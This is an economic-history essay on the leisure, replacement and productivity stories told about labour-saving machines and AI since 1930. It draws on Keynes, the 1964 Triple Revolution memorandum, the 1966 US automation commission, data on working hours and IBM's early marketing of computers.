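# How public narratives about AI and employment moved between leisure, job replacement and productivity for executives

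## Three stories about machines and work, and how to test them

Since 1930, people discussing labour-saving machines, from factory equipment to artificial intelligence (AI), have kept returning to three claims about how these machines will affect work. The leisure narrative is the claim that machines will let people work much less without becoming poorer. The replacement narrative is the claim that machines will do people's jobs and leave many of them without work. The productivity narrative is the claim that machines will get more output from each worker or each unit of money spent. *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now* (Shiller, 2019) defines a narrative as the telling of a story that gives events a meaning and often a lesson. An economic narrative can serve as a rough economic model for people who have never studied economics.

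The leisure narrative is usually aimed at citizens and voters, because shorter hours for everybody would probably need new laws, union agreements or a different kind of economy. In *Technology and work*, the economist David Spencer (2023) compares three writers who disagreed about what it would take. Karl Marx expected more free time under communism, once workers controlled the machines. John Stuart Mill wanted economic growth to slow down so that free time could expand. John Maynard Keynes forecast a 15-hour week by 2030 in a 1930 essay, and expected capitalism to get there by itself.

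People usually tell the replacement narrative to workers and policymakers, but for quite different purposes. In *Automation and the Future of Work*, the economic historian Aaron Benanav cites Barack Obama's warning, in his farewell address as US president, that automation was making good middle-class jobs obsolete. Benanav also describes billboards in San Francisco that threatened fast-food workers with replacement by touchscreens if a higher minimum wage became law. He adds that many fast-food workers in Europe already worked beside touchscreens and often earned more than those in the US.

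Executives and investors mostly hear the productivity narrative. Karel Čapek included a version of this sales pitch in *Rossum's Universal Robots*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot". The head of a robot company tells a visitor that the best worker is the cheapest one. Shiller points out that the play omits the possibility that robots might make anyone unemployed. Čapek's company and the San Francisco billboards described much the same thing, a machine in a worker's place, but framed it differently, stressing different aspects and so suggesting different ways to judge it.

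### One gain and three ways to use it

All three narratives start from the same event: an hour of work yields more than it used to. Economists call output per hour worked labour productivity, and an identity (an equation that holds by definition) connects it to hours and jobs:

output = output per hour × hours per worker × number of workers

Suppose a firm employs 100 people who each work 40 hours a week and make one unit of product an hour. The firm makes 4,000 units a week. New machines then raise each worker's output by 25 per cent, to 1.25 units an hour. The firm now has several options.

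| Choice | People | Hours each | Total hours | Units made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Shorter week | 100 | 32 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Fewer people | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| More output | 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| A mixture | 90 | 40 | 3,600 | 4,500 |

The options differ in who gets the gain (ignoring the cost of the machines). The 32-hour week fits the leisure narrative only if weekly pay stays the same, which means hourly pay rises by 25 per cent and the workers get the whole gain. With 80 people at the old wage, the firm's wage bill falls by a fifth, and the money goes to the owners, or to customers if the firm cuts its prices. Making 5,000 units helps the firm only if it can sell the extra 1,000.

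The arithmetic doesn't determine which row of the table comes about. People decide that, and some have more say than others. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a critical review of common stories about AI, makes this point against the picture of AI as a "job killer". It argues that the outcome depends mainly on law, company strategy and political decisions, and that talk of job-killing machines hides the people responsible. The nineteenth-century record gives little reason to expect a shorter week by default. According to Spencer, Marx saw employers using machinery to lengthen the working day and speed up the work. Mill thought that machines had merely "enabled a greater population to live the same life of drudgery and imprisonment".

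For a whole economy, it is easier to work with growth rates, because small percentage changes in the parts of the identity roughly add up. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a regular release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that the output of American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 1.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Output per hour grew by 1.4 per cent and total hours worked by 0.3 per cent. Businesses used more hours even though productivity rose, because output grew faster than productivity. If output had grown by only 1 per cent with the same productivity gain, total hours would have fallen by about 0.4 per cent.

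A rise in productivity is not enough to predict what will happen to jobs. In Benanav's example of a car plant, better machines mean that fewer workers are needed to make a given number of cars, so whether the plant cuts jobs depends on how many more cars it makes. Until the 1960s, manufacturing employment grew fastest in the industries where technology was improving fastest. Prices fell most in those industries, and customers bought much more.

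The exception is when a machine takes over an occupation completely, as happened to telephone switchboard operators. Growth in the number of calls then doesn't bring the operators back. Benanav uses the word "automation" only for such cases, not for machines that make workers more productive in an occupation that continues. He concedes that the two are very hard to tell apart in practice. Even the complete loss of an occupation doesn't necessarily reduce total employment, since the former operators may find other work.

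### Why theory does not settle the number of jobs

Whether they find it depends on the demand for labour. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Three effects matter in this framework.

Suppose an insurance company buys software that reads claim forms. The clerks who used to read them lose that task. This is the displacement effect, the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. But claims now cost less to process, so the company can lower its prices and sell more policies. It then needs more people for work the software cannot do, such as inspecting damaged houses. Economists call this mechanism the productivity effect, which is different from the productivity narrative. Later the company may hire people to check the software's decisions, a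 job that did not exist before. This is the reinstatement effect, the rise in demand for labour when technology creates new tasks for people.

*New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a plain-language summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, says that automation raises demand for labour if its productivity effect is larger than its displacement effect, and lowers it if the displacement effect is larger. A machine that costs almost as much as the people it replaces is therefore bad for workers, because it displaces them but hardly lowers prices, so little new demand follows. A machine that makes a product far cheaper may displace just as many people and still lead to more hiring elsewhere. In either case, automation reduces labour's share, the part of output that goes to workers rather than to owners, so this share can shrink even while employment and wages rise.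 New tasks for people raise the share again.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also tried to measure these effects, inferring them from industry-level data. They attributed the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to stronger displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. That the balance shifted within one lifetime weakens the case for assuming that the next technology will work out like the last.

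Economists have disagreed about this balance for two centuries. In 1821 David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his main book, admitting that he had been mistaken. He now thought that machines could raise the income of landlords and capitalists while shrinking the fund that labourers lived on. His example was a farmer who replaces hired men with horses and spends on horse feed what used to feed the men. But Alfred Marshall argued in his 1890 textbook that although machinery made manual skill unnecessary, it also made businesses larger and more complicated, which created more work than it destroyed. Shiller, who tells this history, notes that Marshall's optimism is "not a theorem in basic economics", and that manual workers could still fare as Ricardo feared. Horses eventually did lose their work to machines. The economist Wassily Leontief observed that mechanisation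 removed most of the need for them, and their numbers collapsed.

### How economic stories spread, fade and return

In *Narrative Economics*, Shiller (2017) proposes that economic stories spread from person to person like diseases. He applies an epidemic model that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. The model divides a population into people who have not yet caught the story (S), people who are passing it on (I) and people who have lost interest (R). In each unit of time, c × S × I people start telling the story and r × I people stop, where c is the contagion rate and r is the forgetting rate.

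The number of tellers grows as long as c × S is larger than r. In Shiller's example there are 100 people, one of whom knows the story at the start, with c at 0.005 and r at 0.05. At first c × S is about 0.5, ten times the forgetting rate, so the story spreads quickly. The number of tellers peaks at about 67, when only 10 people have yet to catch the story. It then declines, although neither rate has changed, because too few people are left to catch it. The ratio of c to r determines how many people the story reaches in the end. If both rates are low, the same rise and fall can take decades. The story's truth affects the calculation only if it makes the story more contagious, and Shiller concludes that an idea's long-run influence is no evidence that it was correct.

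In this simplest version, a story that has faded never comes back. Shiller also considers a variant in which people become susceptible again, and suggests that stories mutate like viruses and then start new epidemics. Fears about machines and jobs fit that description fairly well. The phrase "technological unemployment", meaning job loss that occurs when employers save labour faster than they find new uses for it, became common in books in the 1920s and 1930s. The fear returned in the 1960s under a newly popular word, "automation". Benanav identifies visions of the automated factory in the 1930s, 1950s, 1980s and 2010s, each accompanied or soon followed by predictions of mass unemployment.

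He explains the pattern differently. In his view, talk of automation returns whenever the economy provides too few jobs, and people then blame technology for a shortage that has other causes. Shiller thinks a new story can itself change how people spend and hire. Both accounts could be partly right, and the timing of the stories alone cannot separate them, since a story that people tell in a slump may be a cause of the slump or a response to it. Shiller acknowledges this, and he knows of no controlled experiment proving that changes in popular stories cause booms or recessions.

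Politicians, advertisers and other interested parties also adjust stories to make them spread. Shiller's main illustration is the Laffer curve, a diagram relating tax rates to tax revenue that American politicians used to justify tax cuts. The idea behind it was centuries old, but it became famous after 1978, when the journalist Jude Wanniski published a colourful account of the economist Arthur Laffer drawing the curve on a restaurant napkin in front of powerful officials. Laffer could not remember the event.

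Researchers usually track such stories by counting words in newspapers and books, but these counts are easy to misread. By Shiller's count, newspapers mentioned the "Great Depression" far more often in 2009 than in the 1930s, partly because people living through it had not yet settled on the name. More fundamentally, frequent mentions of a story do not show that people believed it or acted on it. A journalist may repeat a prediction to mock it. People can also go on acting on an idea they no longer discuss, so an absence of mentions is hard to interpret too.

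Direct evidence that stories change beliefs comes from research on inflation rather than employment. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025) reviews this research, including randomised experiments in which exposure to media stories shifted what people expected. Other studies in the review found that news coverage moved expectations only when inflation was already high. It seems plausible that stories about job loss also have more effect when people are already worried about their jobs, but the inflation research cannot establish that.

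### Which measurement tests which story

A story's popularity is no guide to its truth, so each story has to be tested against outside evidence. The leisure story can be tested with data on hours worked, the replacement story with employment and unemployment, and the productivity story with output per hour, though each of these measures needs some care.

Average hours can fall because people choose a shorter week or because they cannot find full-time work, and only the first is leisure. Benanav argues that weak demand for labour now appears mainly as under-employment, so a fall in hours supports the leisure narrative only where incomes hold up. Weekly hours also miss free time taken in other forms, above all retirement.

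The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so the number of people employed matters too. Neither figure shows whether people have lost good jobs and ended up in demeaning ones, a fear prominent in Shiller's history. Employment can also fall for reasons unrelated to machines, such as a recession. The identity implies that if machines were replacing workers on a large scale while output held steady, output per hour would have to rise sharply. A fall in employment without such a rise points to some other cause.

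Output per hour is an estimate. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in six consecutive quarters of 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. A national figure also cannot test every claim a seller makes to an executive, because one firm can profit from a machine by taking customers from its rivals, with little gain for the economy as a whole. Heavy spending on a technology may also fail to show in measured productivity, a pattern economists call the productivity paradox.

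Finally, a forecast needs a date to be testable. In 2030, anyone will be able to compare Keynes's 15-hour week with actual working hours. Elon Musk's prediction, which Benanav quotes, that a universal basic income will become increasingly "necessary" over time has no date. Benanav warns against dismissing automation forecasts just because earlier ones failed, since the breakthrough could still come at any time. That is a fair point, but it also means that no year's employment figures could count against a forecast without a deadline.

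## Leisure and mass unemployment predicted together, 1930 to 1966

### Keynes's century of growth

The best-known version of the leisure narrative dates from the start of the Great Depression. Keynes (1930) told readers of *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that they were too gloomy. He wrote that Britain was suffering from "the growing-pains of over-rapid changes", and he wanted to look past the slump to the standard of living a hundred years ahead.

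Keynes's argument starts from compound growth. In his account, living standards hardly changed in the four thousand years before 1700 because important inventions were rare and people did not accumulate capital (machines, buildings and other equipment for production). Then inventions multiplied and capital began to accumulate. As an example, Keynes used the £40,000 that Elizabeth I had left from Francis Drake's plunder of 1580, which she invested in trade. He calculated that, at 3¼ per cent a year, this sum would have grown to roughly the £4 billion of foreign investments that Britain owned in 1930.

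He assumed slower growth for the coming century. Capital growing at 2 per cent a year would increase about sevenfold in a hundred years, and he thought technical efficiency in Europe was rising by more than 1 per cent a year. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high by 2030. This prediction is less bold than it sounds, because it requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year.

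Keynes treated technological unemployment as a side effect of this growth. He thought that within his readers' lifetimes, farms, mines and factories might need only a quarter of the human effort they had been using. He called the resulting unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" but did not explain how it would end. In a reassessment that borrows Keynes's title, *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, Bibow (2024) points out that Keynes had not yet worked out how a shortage of demand can keep unemployment high. He did so six years later, in his *General Theory*.

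Keynes expected that people who could earn eight times as much would choose to work less. He divided human needs into two classes. Absolute needs, such as food and shelter, are the same whatever the neighbours have, and people can satisfy them. Relative needs are for things that make people feel superior to others, and these may have no limit. He expected people to turn to other pursuits once they had met their absolute needs, provided there were no important wars or increases in population.

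Keynes also dreaded this prospect. People had learned to strive and not to enjoy, and he feared a general "nervous breakdown" like the one he saw among well-off wives whose wealth had taken away their traditional tasks. He offered his famous fifteen-hour week as a remedy. He thought most people would need some work to be content, so society should share out what was left: "Three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week may put off the problem".

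Later writers usually treat Keynes's fifteen-hour week as a forecast for 2030. Bibow doubts that Keynes meant it as one, because Keynes described a gradual change in which more and more people would escape economic need. Keynes also warned that people would have to go on worshipping avarice for at least another hundred years. A 40-hour week in 2030 would therefore be weaker evidence against the essay than the usual reading implies, although Bibow agrees that people now work much more than Keynes thought likely.

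Keynes left open how much of the growth people would take as income and how much as free time. Suppose that output per hour and hourly pay both rise fivefold, and that everyone starts with a 40-hour week.

| Hours per week | Weekly income, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 40 | 5 times |
| 30 | 3.75 times |
| 20 | 2.5 times |
| 15 | about 1.9 times |
| 8 | the same |

People who chose the 15-hour week would be almost twice as rich as before, which is still less than the four to eight times that Keynes predicted. To reach that range on 15 hours a week, they would need output per hour to rise between 11 and 21 times. Working fewer hours reduces income at any given level of output per hour, so a society could easily reach the income Keynes predicted without also reaching the 15-hour week.

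### The dispute during the Depression

Ten years after Keynes called technological unemployment temporary, Americans were still debating it. In 1938 Karl Compton, the physicist who headed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that for industry as a whole "technological unemployment is a myth", because new technology had created whole industries and lower prices had brought goods within reach of many more buyers. He accepted that the effects on individual workers were often painful. Roosevelt (1940), in his *Annual Message to the Congress*, nevertheless spoke of the task of finding jobs faster than invention could take them away.

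Both men could have been right. Compton was describing the total number of jobs over a long period, while the president had to answer to people who were out of work at the time.

### A new word and a shorter week

The word "automation" entered the argument after the Second World War. The historian Jason Resnikoff traces it to a 1946 remark by D. S. Harder, Ford's vice president of production, according to *The Robot Revolution That Never Came*, Chris Tilly's review in Catalyst of Resnikoff's book *Labor's End*. The consultant John Diebold gave the word a stricter meaning in 1952. Under his definition, a factory's owner had to redesign its processes, and sometimes its product, around automatic control, so adding a few machines to an existing factory did not count.

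In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that automatic machines would cause unemployment beside which the depression of the 1930s "will seem a pleasant joke", as quoted in an account of the period in The American Interest. Diebold was less alarmed, and complained that critics argued from anecdotes. He, too, thought a three-day working week was a distinct possibility, though not soon.

Most union leaders did not oppose automation and hoped it would remove the dirtiest jobs and let workers move up to better ones. One congressional subcommittee reported that no witness at its hearings had opposed automation. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, which quotes this finding with approval, also promises more leisure hours for everybody. Because the work comes from the free-market camp, it shows that the leisure narrative appealed beyond the left.

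The unions wanted a share of the gain. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, which meant raising hourly pay by a third. If output per hour grew by 3 per cent a year, employers could have paid for this out of nearly ten years of productivity gains, as long as weekly pay did not rise in the meantime.

Many union members saw the shorter week mainly as a defence against losing their jobs. In 1963 *Life* magazine photographed the Milwaukee-Matic, an automatic machine tool, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. Akst retells the story in *Automation Anxiety* and quotes a union official at a plant that had installed one. The official said that the plant no longer needed 40 per cent of its toolmakers or 50 per cent of its machine operators, and that without a shorter week 60 per cent of the members would be out of work. The 60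 per cent figure is higher than either of the others, so it was probably a bargaining claim more than a count, unless other trades at the plant were doing even worse.

Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, was unenthusiastic about the 30-hour week. He believed Americans were not ready to use the extra leisure "intelligently", according to The American Interest. He pushed instead for a guaranteed annual wage. An employer who has to pay workers all year, even when there is no work for them, saves much less by replacing them with a machine.

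### The fear of too much free time

Reuther's worry was common among intellectuals. The sociologist David Riesman proposed a federal Office of Recreation to help Americans cope with their coming free time. He imagined that a future recession might call for a "Play Progress Administration", a joking reference to the Works Progress Administration, which gave jobs to the unemployed in the 1930s. The psychologist Erich Fromm feared that both work and leisure would become unfulfilling. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse disagreed and called automation and the leisure it would bring "the first prerequisite for freedom".

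Life (1964) presented the same question to a mass readership through the story of Charlie Cooper, a 46-year-old London clerk who won $630,000 in a football pool, quit his $29-a-week job and concluded that there was "no point in doing any more".

The average working week had shrunk by a quarter in the first half of the century, Akst notes, and forecasters assumed it would keep shrinking. As late as 1974 the US Interior Department warned that leisure might become "the most perplexing problem of the future". Commentators worried about what people would do with abundance when jobs were plentiful, but their worry shifted to the machines when unemployment rose.

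### The alarm of the early 1960s

Robert Theobald, a consulting economist in New York, combined the predictions of leisure and mass unemployment. In *The Challenge of Abundance* (1961) he asked whether Americans were ready to triple or quadruple their standard of living by 2000 and cut their working hours by the same factor. Doing both would have required output per hour to grow by 6 or 7 per cent a year for four decades, about twice the rate at the time.

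In his next book, *Free Men and Free Markets* (1963), Theobald called on the government to pay everybody a "Due Income", a forerunner of today's proposals for a universal basic income. He saw little merit in job-creation policies. According to Shiller, Theobald asked what was good about keeping people on an assembly line, and trusted them to find more meaningful things to do. For a few years he was among the most famous economists in America, but he is almost forgotten now.

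In March 1964 Theobald joined a group of writers, activists, academics and scientists who sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution* (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). It eventually had 35 signatories, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin, the car worker James Boggs, and Todd Gitlin and Tom Hayden of Students for a Democratic Society. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the group's word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The memorandum was mostly about cybernation.

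The committee argued that most people in an industrial economy get the right to consume by holding a job, but machines could produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. People who lost their jobs to machines could buy very little, so firms would sell less and lay off more workers. The economy would then have idle factories and poor people at the same time, even though it could supply everyone. It concluded that the country's main problem was how to distribute goods, since producing them was becoming easy.

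To support this, the signatories noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, while official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent and was about 30 per cent among Black teenagers. Counting people who had given up looking for work, they estimated that over 8 million Americans wanted jobs and had none, twice the official number. They also claimed that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962 "through its own efforts". That figure must have excluded private jobs that depended on government spending, because by their own account some private jobs were counted neither in it nor in the public sector. Leaving those jobs out makes the private economy look weaker than it was.

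They demanded that the government guarantee every person and family "an adequate income as a matter of right". For the transition they proposed:

- training an extra 100,000 teachers a year
- spending at least $2 billion a year more on public works
- building 700,000 to 1 million homes a year
- a tax reform that would redistribute income
- government licensing powers to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation.

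Some members of the committee wanted to create jobs during the transition, but Theobald and Boggs refused to endorse this list. They expected machines to take the new conventional jobs too, so they thought most of the proposals suited the old economy of scarcity.

The White House replied politely within weeks, mentioning Johnson's "war on poverty" and his request for a commission on technological change. Life called the signatories "far-out thinkers".

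The computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon went further than the committee, forecasting that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man could do. According to Shiller, Simon argued in *The Shape of Automation* that machines might completely automate the jobs of doctors, company presidents and college professors. But he did not expect mass unemployment or a glut of goods. He called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from population growth, poverty and the atomic bomb.

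Simon and Heilbroner disagreed publicly about whether demand would keep up with rising incomes. Simon expected the average family to earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, early in the twenty-first century. Heilbroner calculated that the same growth rate would raise that income to $224,000 a century after he wrote. He argued that demand would reach a ceiling by then or much sooner, unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". Simon answered that people would think of reasonable ways to spend the money "without vomiting". Akst judges that Simon was right about spending but overestimated how much families would earn, because middle-class incomes later stagnated.

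George Terborgh spoke for manufacturers. His *The Automation Hysteria* (1965), which Shiller cites, attacked a "huge spate of alarmist literature" that predicted worse unemployment than in the Depression. Its publishers included the Machinery and Allied Products Institute, a trade association of equipment makers, who had an obvious reason to want the alarm to end. Computer makers had a more delicate task because they were selling office machines to managers as a way to save labour.

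### Weak demand or new machines

Economists and officials disagreed about why unemployment had stayed high since the 1950s. Expansionists blamed weak demand, meaning that households, firms and the government were not buying enough to keep everyone employed. They proposed cutting taxes or raising public spending. Structuralists argued that automation had permanently removed particular jobs, and that the people who lost them lacked the skills for the jobs that remained.

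Ben Seligman, a union research director who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, made the structuralist case in Commentary's *Automation and the State*. He wrote that national output had grown by as much as 6 per cent in a year without creating jobs for the people who needed them most. Workers were losing jobs in mature industries such as cars, steel and clothing, he argued, and customers were unlikely to buy enough extra cars or clothes to bring those workers back.

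President Johnson asked Congress for a commission to recommend how to get the most benefit from technology with the least harm. He signed the law creating it in August 1964 and appointed 14 members, including Reuther, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the economist Robert Solow, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and the inventor Edwin Land. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought their job was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and noted that only two were economists. Thomas Watson of IBM joined later and dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company made them.

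In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected the idea that the country was about to produce so much that paid work would become obsolete. It found that output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. Outside farming, the acceleration was smaller, from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The commission thought that technology was changing faster than before but that there had been no sharp break.

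This undermines the Triple Revolution committee's main evidence. The rate of just over 3.5 per cent that alarmed its members was only about 0.3 points above the postwar trend. Over three years the difference comes to roughly 1 per cent of the labour needed for a given output, which is far too little to explain unemployment of 5.5 per cent.

The commission explained unemployment by comparing growth rates. The unemployment rate stays steady when output grows as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, minus any fall in average hours. For the following years, the commission expected productivity in the whole economy to grow by 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent. Hours had been falling by 0.3 or 0.4 per cent a year, so output had to grow by more than 4 per cent a year to keep unemployment from rising. From 1953 to 1960 output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year and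 unemployment rose, which an extra 0.4 points of annual growth would have prevented.

The members concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", though they did not deny that it eliminated many jobs. Between 1947 and 1964 output per hour on American farms rose by 5.7 per cent a year while farm output rose by only 1.4 per cent, and the number of people working on farms fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. Many who left, especially Black families from the South, moved from rural poverty to poverty in the cities. The structuralists explained well who lost their jobs and where, but they were less convincing about the total.

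Congress cut taxes in early 1964, which tested whether unemployment was mainly structural. If it was, the extra demand should have raised prices and left most of the unemployed without work. The unemployment rate fell from 5.4 per cent to around 5 per cent by August 1964 and, as Conversable Economist (2014) records, to 3.8 per cent by February 1966, when the commission's findings came out. It later reached 3.4 per cent. According to the commission, young people, unskilled workers and Black workers gained more than proportionately, although The Triple Revolution had said that Black unemployment could not be expected to drop substantially.

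The Vietnam War complicates the test, because military spending and recruitment also reduced unemployment. But military spending is also a form of demand, and if machines had made millions of workers unemployable, they would not have got jobs from government weapons orders either. Two of the committee's members, Gitlin and Hayden, sent students to organise the masses of displaced workers they expected to find. Gitlin later admitted that they had failed to make a case for "the quantitative impact of cybernation".

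The commission agreed with the committee more than this quarrel suggests. It proposed 500,000 public service jobs for people who could not find work, and asked Congress to study a minimum income allowance. One form of allowance was the negative income tax, under which people who earn less than a set amount receive money from the tax office instead of paying it. The commission justified the allowance by pointing to poverty and the country's wealth, so people could support it without believing that jobs would disappear.

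Johnson had specifically asked the commission how long the working week should be, but after long debate its members reported that they could not agree on any meaningful recommendation. Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked "the tone of urgency". Two others thought it gave technology too little credit.

### Hours since 1930

The commission also published a long series of American working hours, part of it estimated from older records.

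| Year | Average hours a year | Hours a week, spread over 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 2,662 | 51 |
| 1930 | 2,440 | 47 |
| 1947 | 2,175 | 42 |
| 1964 | 1,999 | 38 |

Hours fell unevenly, dropping to 2,134 in 1934, when many people could not get full-time work, and rising again to 2,403 in 1944. Part of the long-term fall came from more people choosing part-time jobs, so the typical full-time week shrank less than the table suggests.

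From 1930 to 1964, average hours fell by about 0.6 per cent a year. Output per hour grew by roughly 2.6 per cent a year, if the commission's prewar and postwar trends each cover half the period. Americans therefore took a little under a quarter of the gain as free time and the rest as goods and services. Going from 40 hours a week to 15 within a century, while output per hour rises fivefold, means taking about three-fifths of the gain as free time, and no American generation in this record came close to that share. At the 1930 to 1964 pace, average hours would have reached 15 a week in about 2125.

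Bibow, whose account runs to 2023, finds that working hours in the United States and Western Europe kept falling, but more slowly than before. Output per person, meanwhile, reached or exceeded Keynes's range of four to eight times the 1930 level. Bibow offers no single figure for the fall in work, because people now also have longer holidays, more years of education and longer retirements. Counting these would narrow the gap between Keynes's expectation and the outcome, but not close it.

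### Why the money came and the time did not

One explanation draws on Keynes's own distinction between absolute needs and the desire to keep up with others. A general rise in income doesn't satisfy that desire, because the neighbours' income rises too. Bibow adds that leisure became an industry. Keynes imagined people enjoying art and conversation, which cost little, but much modern leisure costs money, and people work to pay for it. Spending on health care and higher education also grew, to levels that Akst says the forecasters of the 1960s had no idea Americans would reach.

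Human nature can't be the whole explanation, since Americans work significantly more than Western Europeans with similar productivity. The economist Edward Prescott attributed the difference to taxes. Bibow finds this unconvincing and gives more weight to institutions, such as Europe's stronger protection for workers, more generous welfare states and cheaper education. Bibow notes that unions in the 1950s commonly expected the working week to shrink markedly. Unions were probably a large part of why hours had fallen. A union or a parliament can obtain a 30-hour week for everybody, which an individual employee can rarely ask for.

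Another explanation is that many people never received the gain. Akst cites the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who calculated that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent, after inflation, between 1969 and 2009. Men in that position could not trade a rising hourly wage for shorter hours. This helps explain why the decline in hours did not speed up as the country grew richer, though it cannot explain why hours fell so slowly before 1969.

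These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. The comparison with Europe is the most informative evidence, because countries with similar technology ended up with different amounts of free time.

### Did talk of automation hide harder work?

Resnikoff thinks both sides in the postwar debate overlooked how automation was changing work. In the University of Illinois Press' *Q&A With Jason Resnikoff, Author of Labor's End*, he says the changes managers called "automation" often did not reduce the amount of human labour but intensified it. Some firms dismissed a few people and made the rest work harder, while others needed more people than before. Firms that installed computers, for example, needed more clerks, although commentators had expected the computer to abolish clerical work.

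In his account, the word worked as an ideology. It made managers' decisions look like a natural force and drew attention away from faster production lines, less skilled jobs and the movement of work to places with lower wages, all of which weakened workers' bargaining power. Critics such as the Triple Revolution committee unintentionally reinforced this ideology, because they accepted that work was disappearing and argued only about how to share the proceeds.

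The figures on clerks support him. White-collar workers rose from 35 to 44 per cent of American employment between 1947 and 1964, and the government expected the number of clerical workers to grow by 31 per cent, or almost 4 million, by 1975.

Productivity is harder for him to explain. Tilly, in Catalyst, calculates that output per manufacturing worker, after inflation, more than doubled between 1947 and 1974, and more than doubled again by 1997. Faster lines and a different mix of products account for some of this, but Tilly attributes most of it to better technology. That seems right. Longer hours were not the cause, since the commission's figures show that private workers outside farming worked about 6 per cent fewer hours in 1964 than in 1947. If effort alone explained the growth, it would have had to double in a generation. Tilly adds that employment could still rise in a plant with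 new machines, because cheaper products sell better and because new equipment breaks down often until people learn to run it.

The evidence on pay is mixed. If automation had already broken workers' bargaining power by the early 1960s, the lowest earners should have fallen behind. The Triple Revolution itself reports that the poorest fifth of Americans received 4.9 per cent of total income in 1944 and 4.7 per cent in 1963, a period when total income grew a great deal. The fall in men's earnings after 1969 fits Resnikoff's account better, but Akst lists foreign trade, technology and greater competition for jobs among its possible causes.

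None of these series measures how hard people worked during each hour. For evidence of that, Resnikoff relies on testimony from factory workers driven close to exhaustion and clerks who were anxious or bored. Other workers had similar complaints, and in the early 1970s workers in American industry responded to faster production lines and duller jobs with waves of strikes and sabotage.

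## How computer makers reassured office buyers, 1950 to 1970

In the 1950s, companies usually bought or rented their first computer to save clerical labour. The managers who had to approve the purchase and the clerks who would work with the machine had good reason to wonder whether it would take their jobs. Computer makers, especially IBM, told the public that computers threatened nobody's job, even though the case for buying one still depended on needing fewer clerks.

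### The giant brain

The first popular book about computers, Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, came out in 1949. Berkeley, a former insurance executive, defined thinking loosely. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Berkeley counted any machine as a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it around and flexibly controlled the sequence. Readers could build one at home from two light bulbs, some relays and two paper-tape readers. But Berkeley also forecast machines that would translate, recognise speech and give psychological therapy, and some of these tasks were people's jobs.

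Magazines took up the theme. The historian Nathan Ensmenger collects their headlines in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*. *Time* asked in 1950, "Can Man Build a Superman?" *Collier's* followed a few years later with "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?", and *Fortune* expected "office robots" to "eliminate the human element". *Fortune* had not dropped the subject by 1964, when it ran a feature by Burck (1964), *Will the computer outwit man?*

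Computer makers had encouraged the comparison with people. In 1948 IBM's Wallace Eckert boasted that his new calculator could predict the moon's positions for the next century in under two years, a job that would take almost 55 years by hand. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* includes this story in its account of research by the historian Charles Yood, who found boxes of cartoons and press cuttings about computers in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, an executive cries beside a computer because one of its buttons now does the job he had when he joined the firm.

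According to Ensmenger, resistance to computers came mostly from managers, who saw more direct effects on their own work and authority than ordinary workers did. Herbert Simon's forecast that machines might take over even company presidents' jobs gave them another reason to worry.

### What happened to IBM's game-playing programs

IBM's own researchers made office buyers harder to reassure. Nathaniel Rochester, who designed the company's 701 computer, helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. He also managed two projects that attracted the press, Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program and Alex Bernstein's chess program.

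The best-known account of what followed is in Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*, quoted in *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan. IBM had let Bernstein use its first 704 computer in the hope that a good chess program would convince businesspeople that computers could handle problems as hard as theirs. But stockholders demanded that the company's president, T. J. Watson, explain why IBM was wasting money on games. Sales executives worried that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy, so they ran a hard-sell campaign that presented the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron". Their argument went back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, who had written that a machine can do only what people tell it to do.

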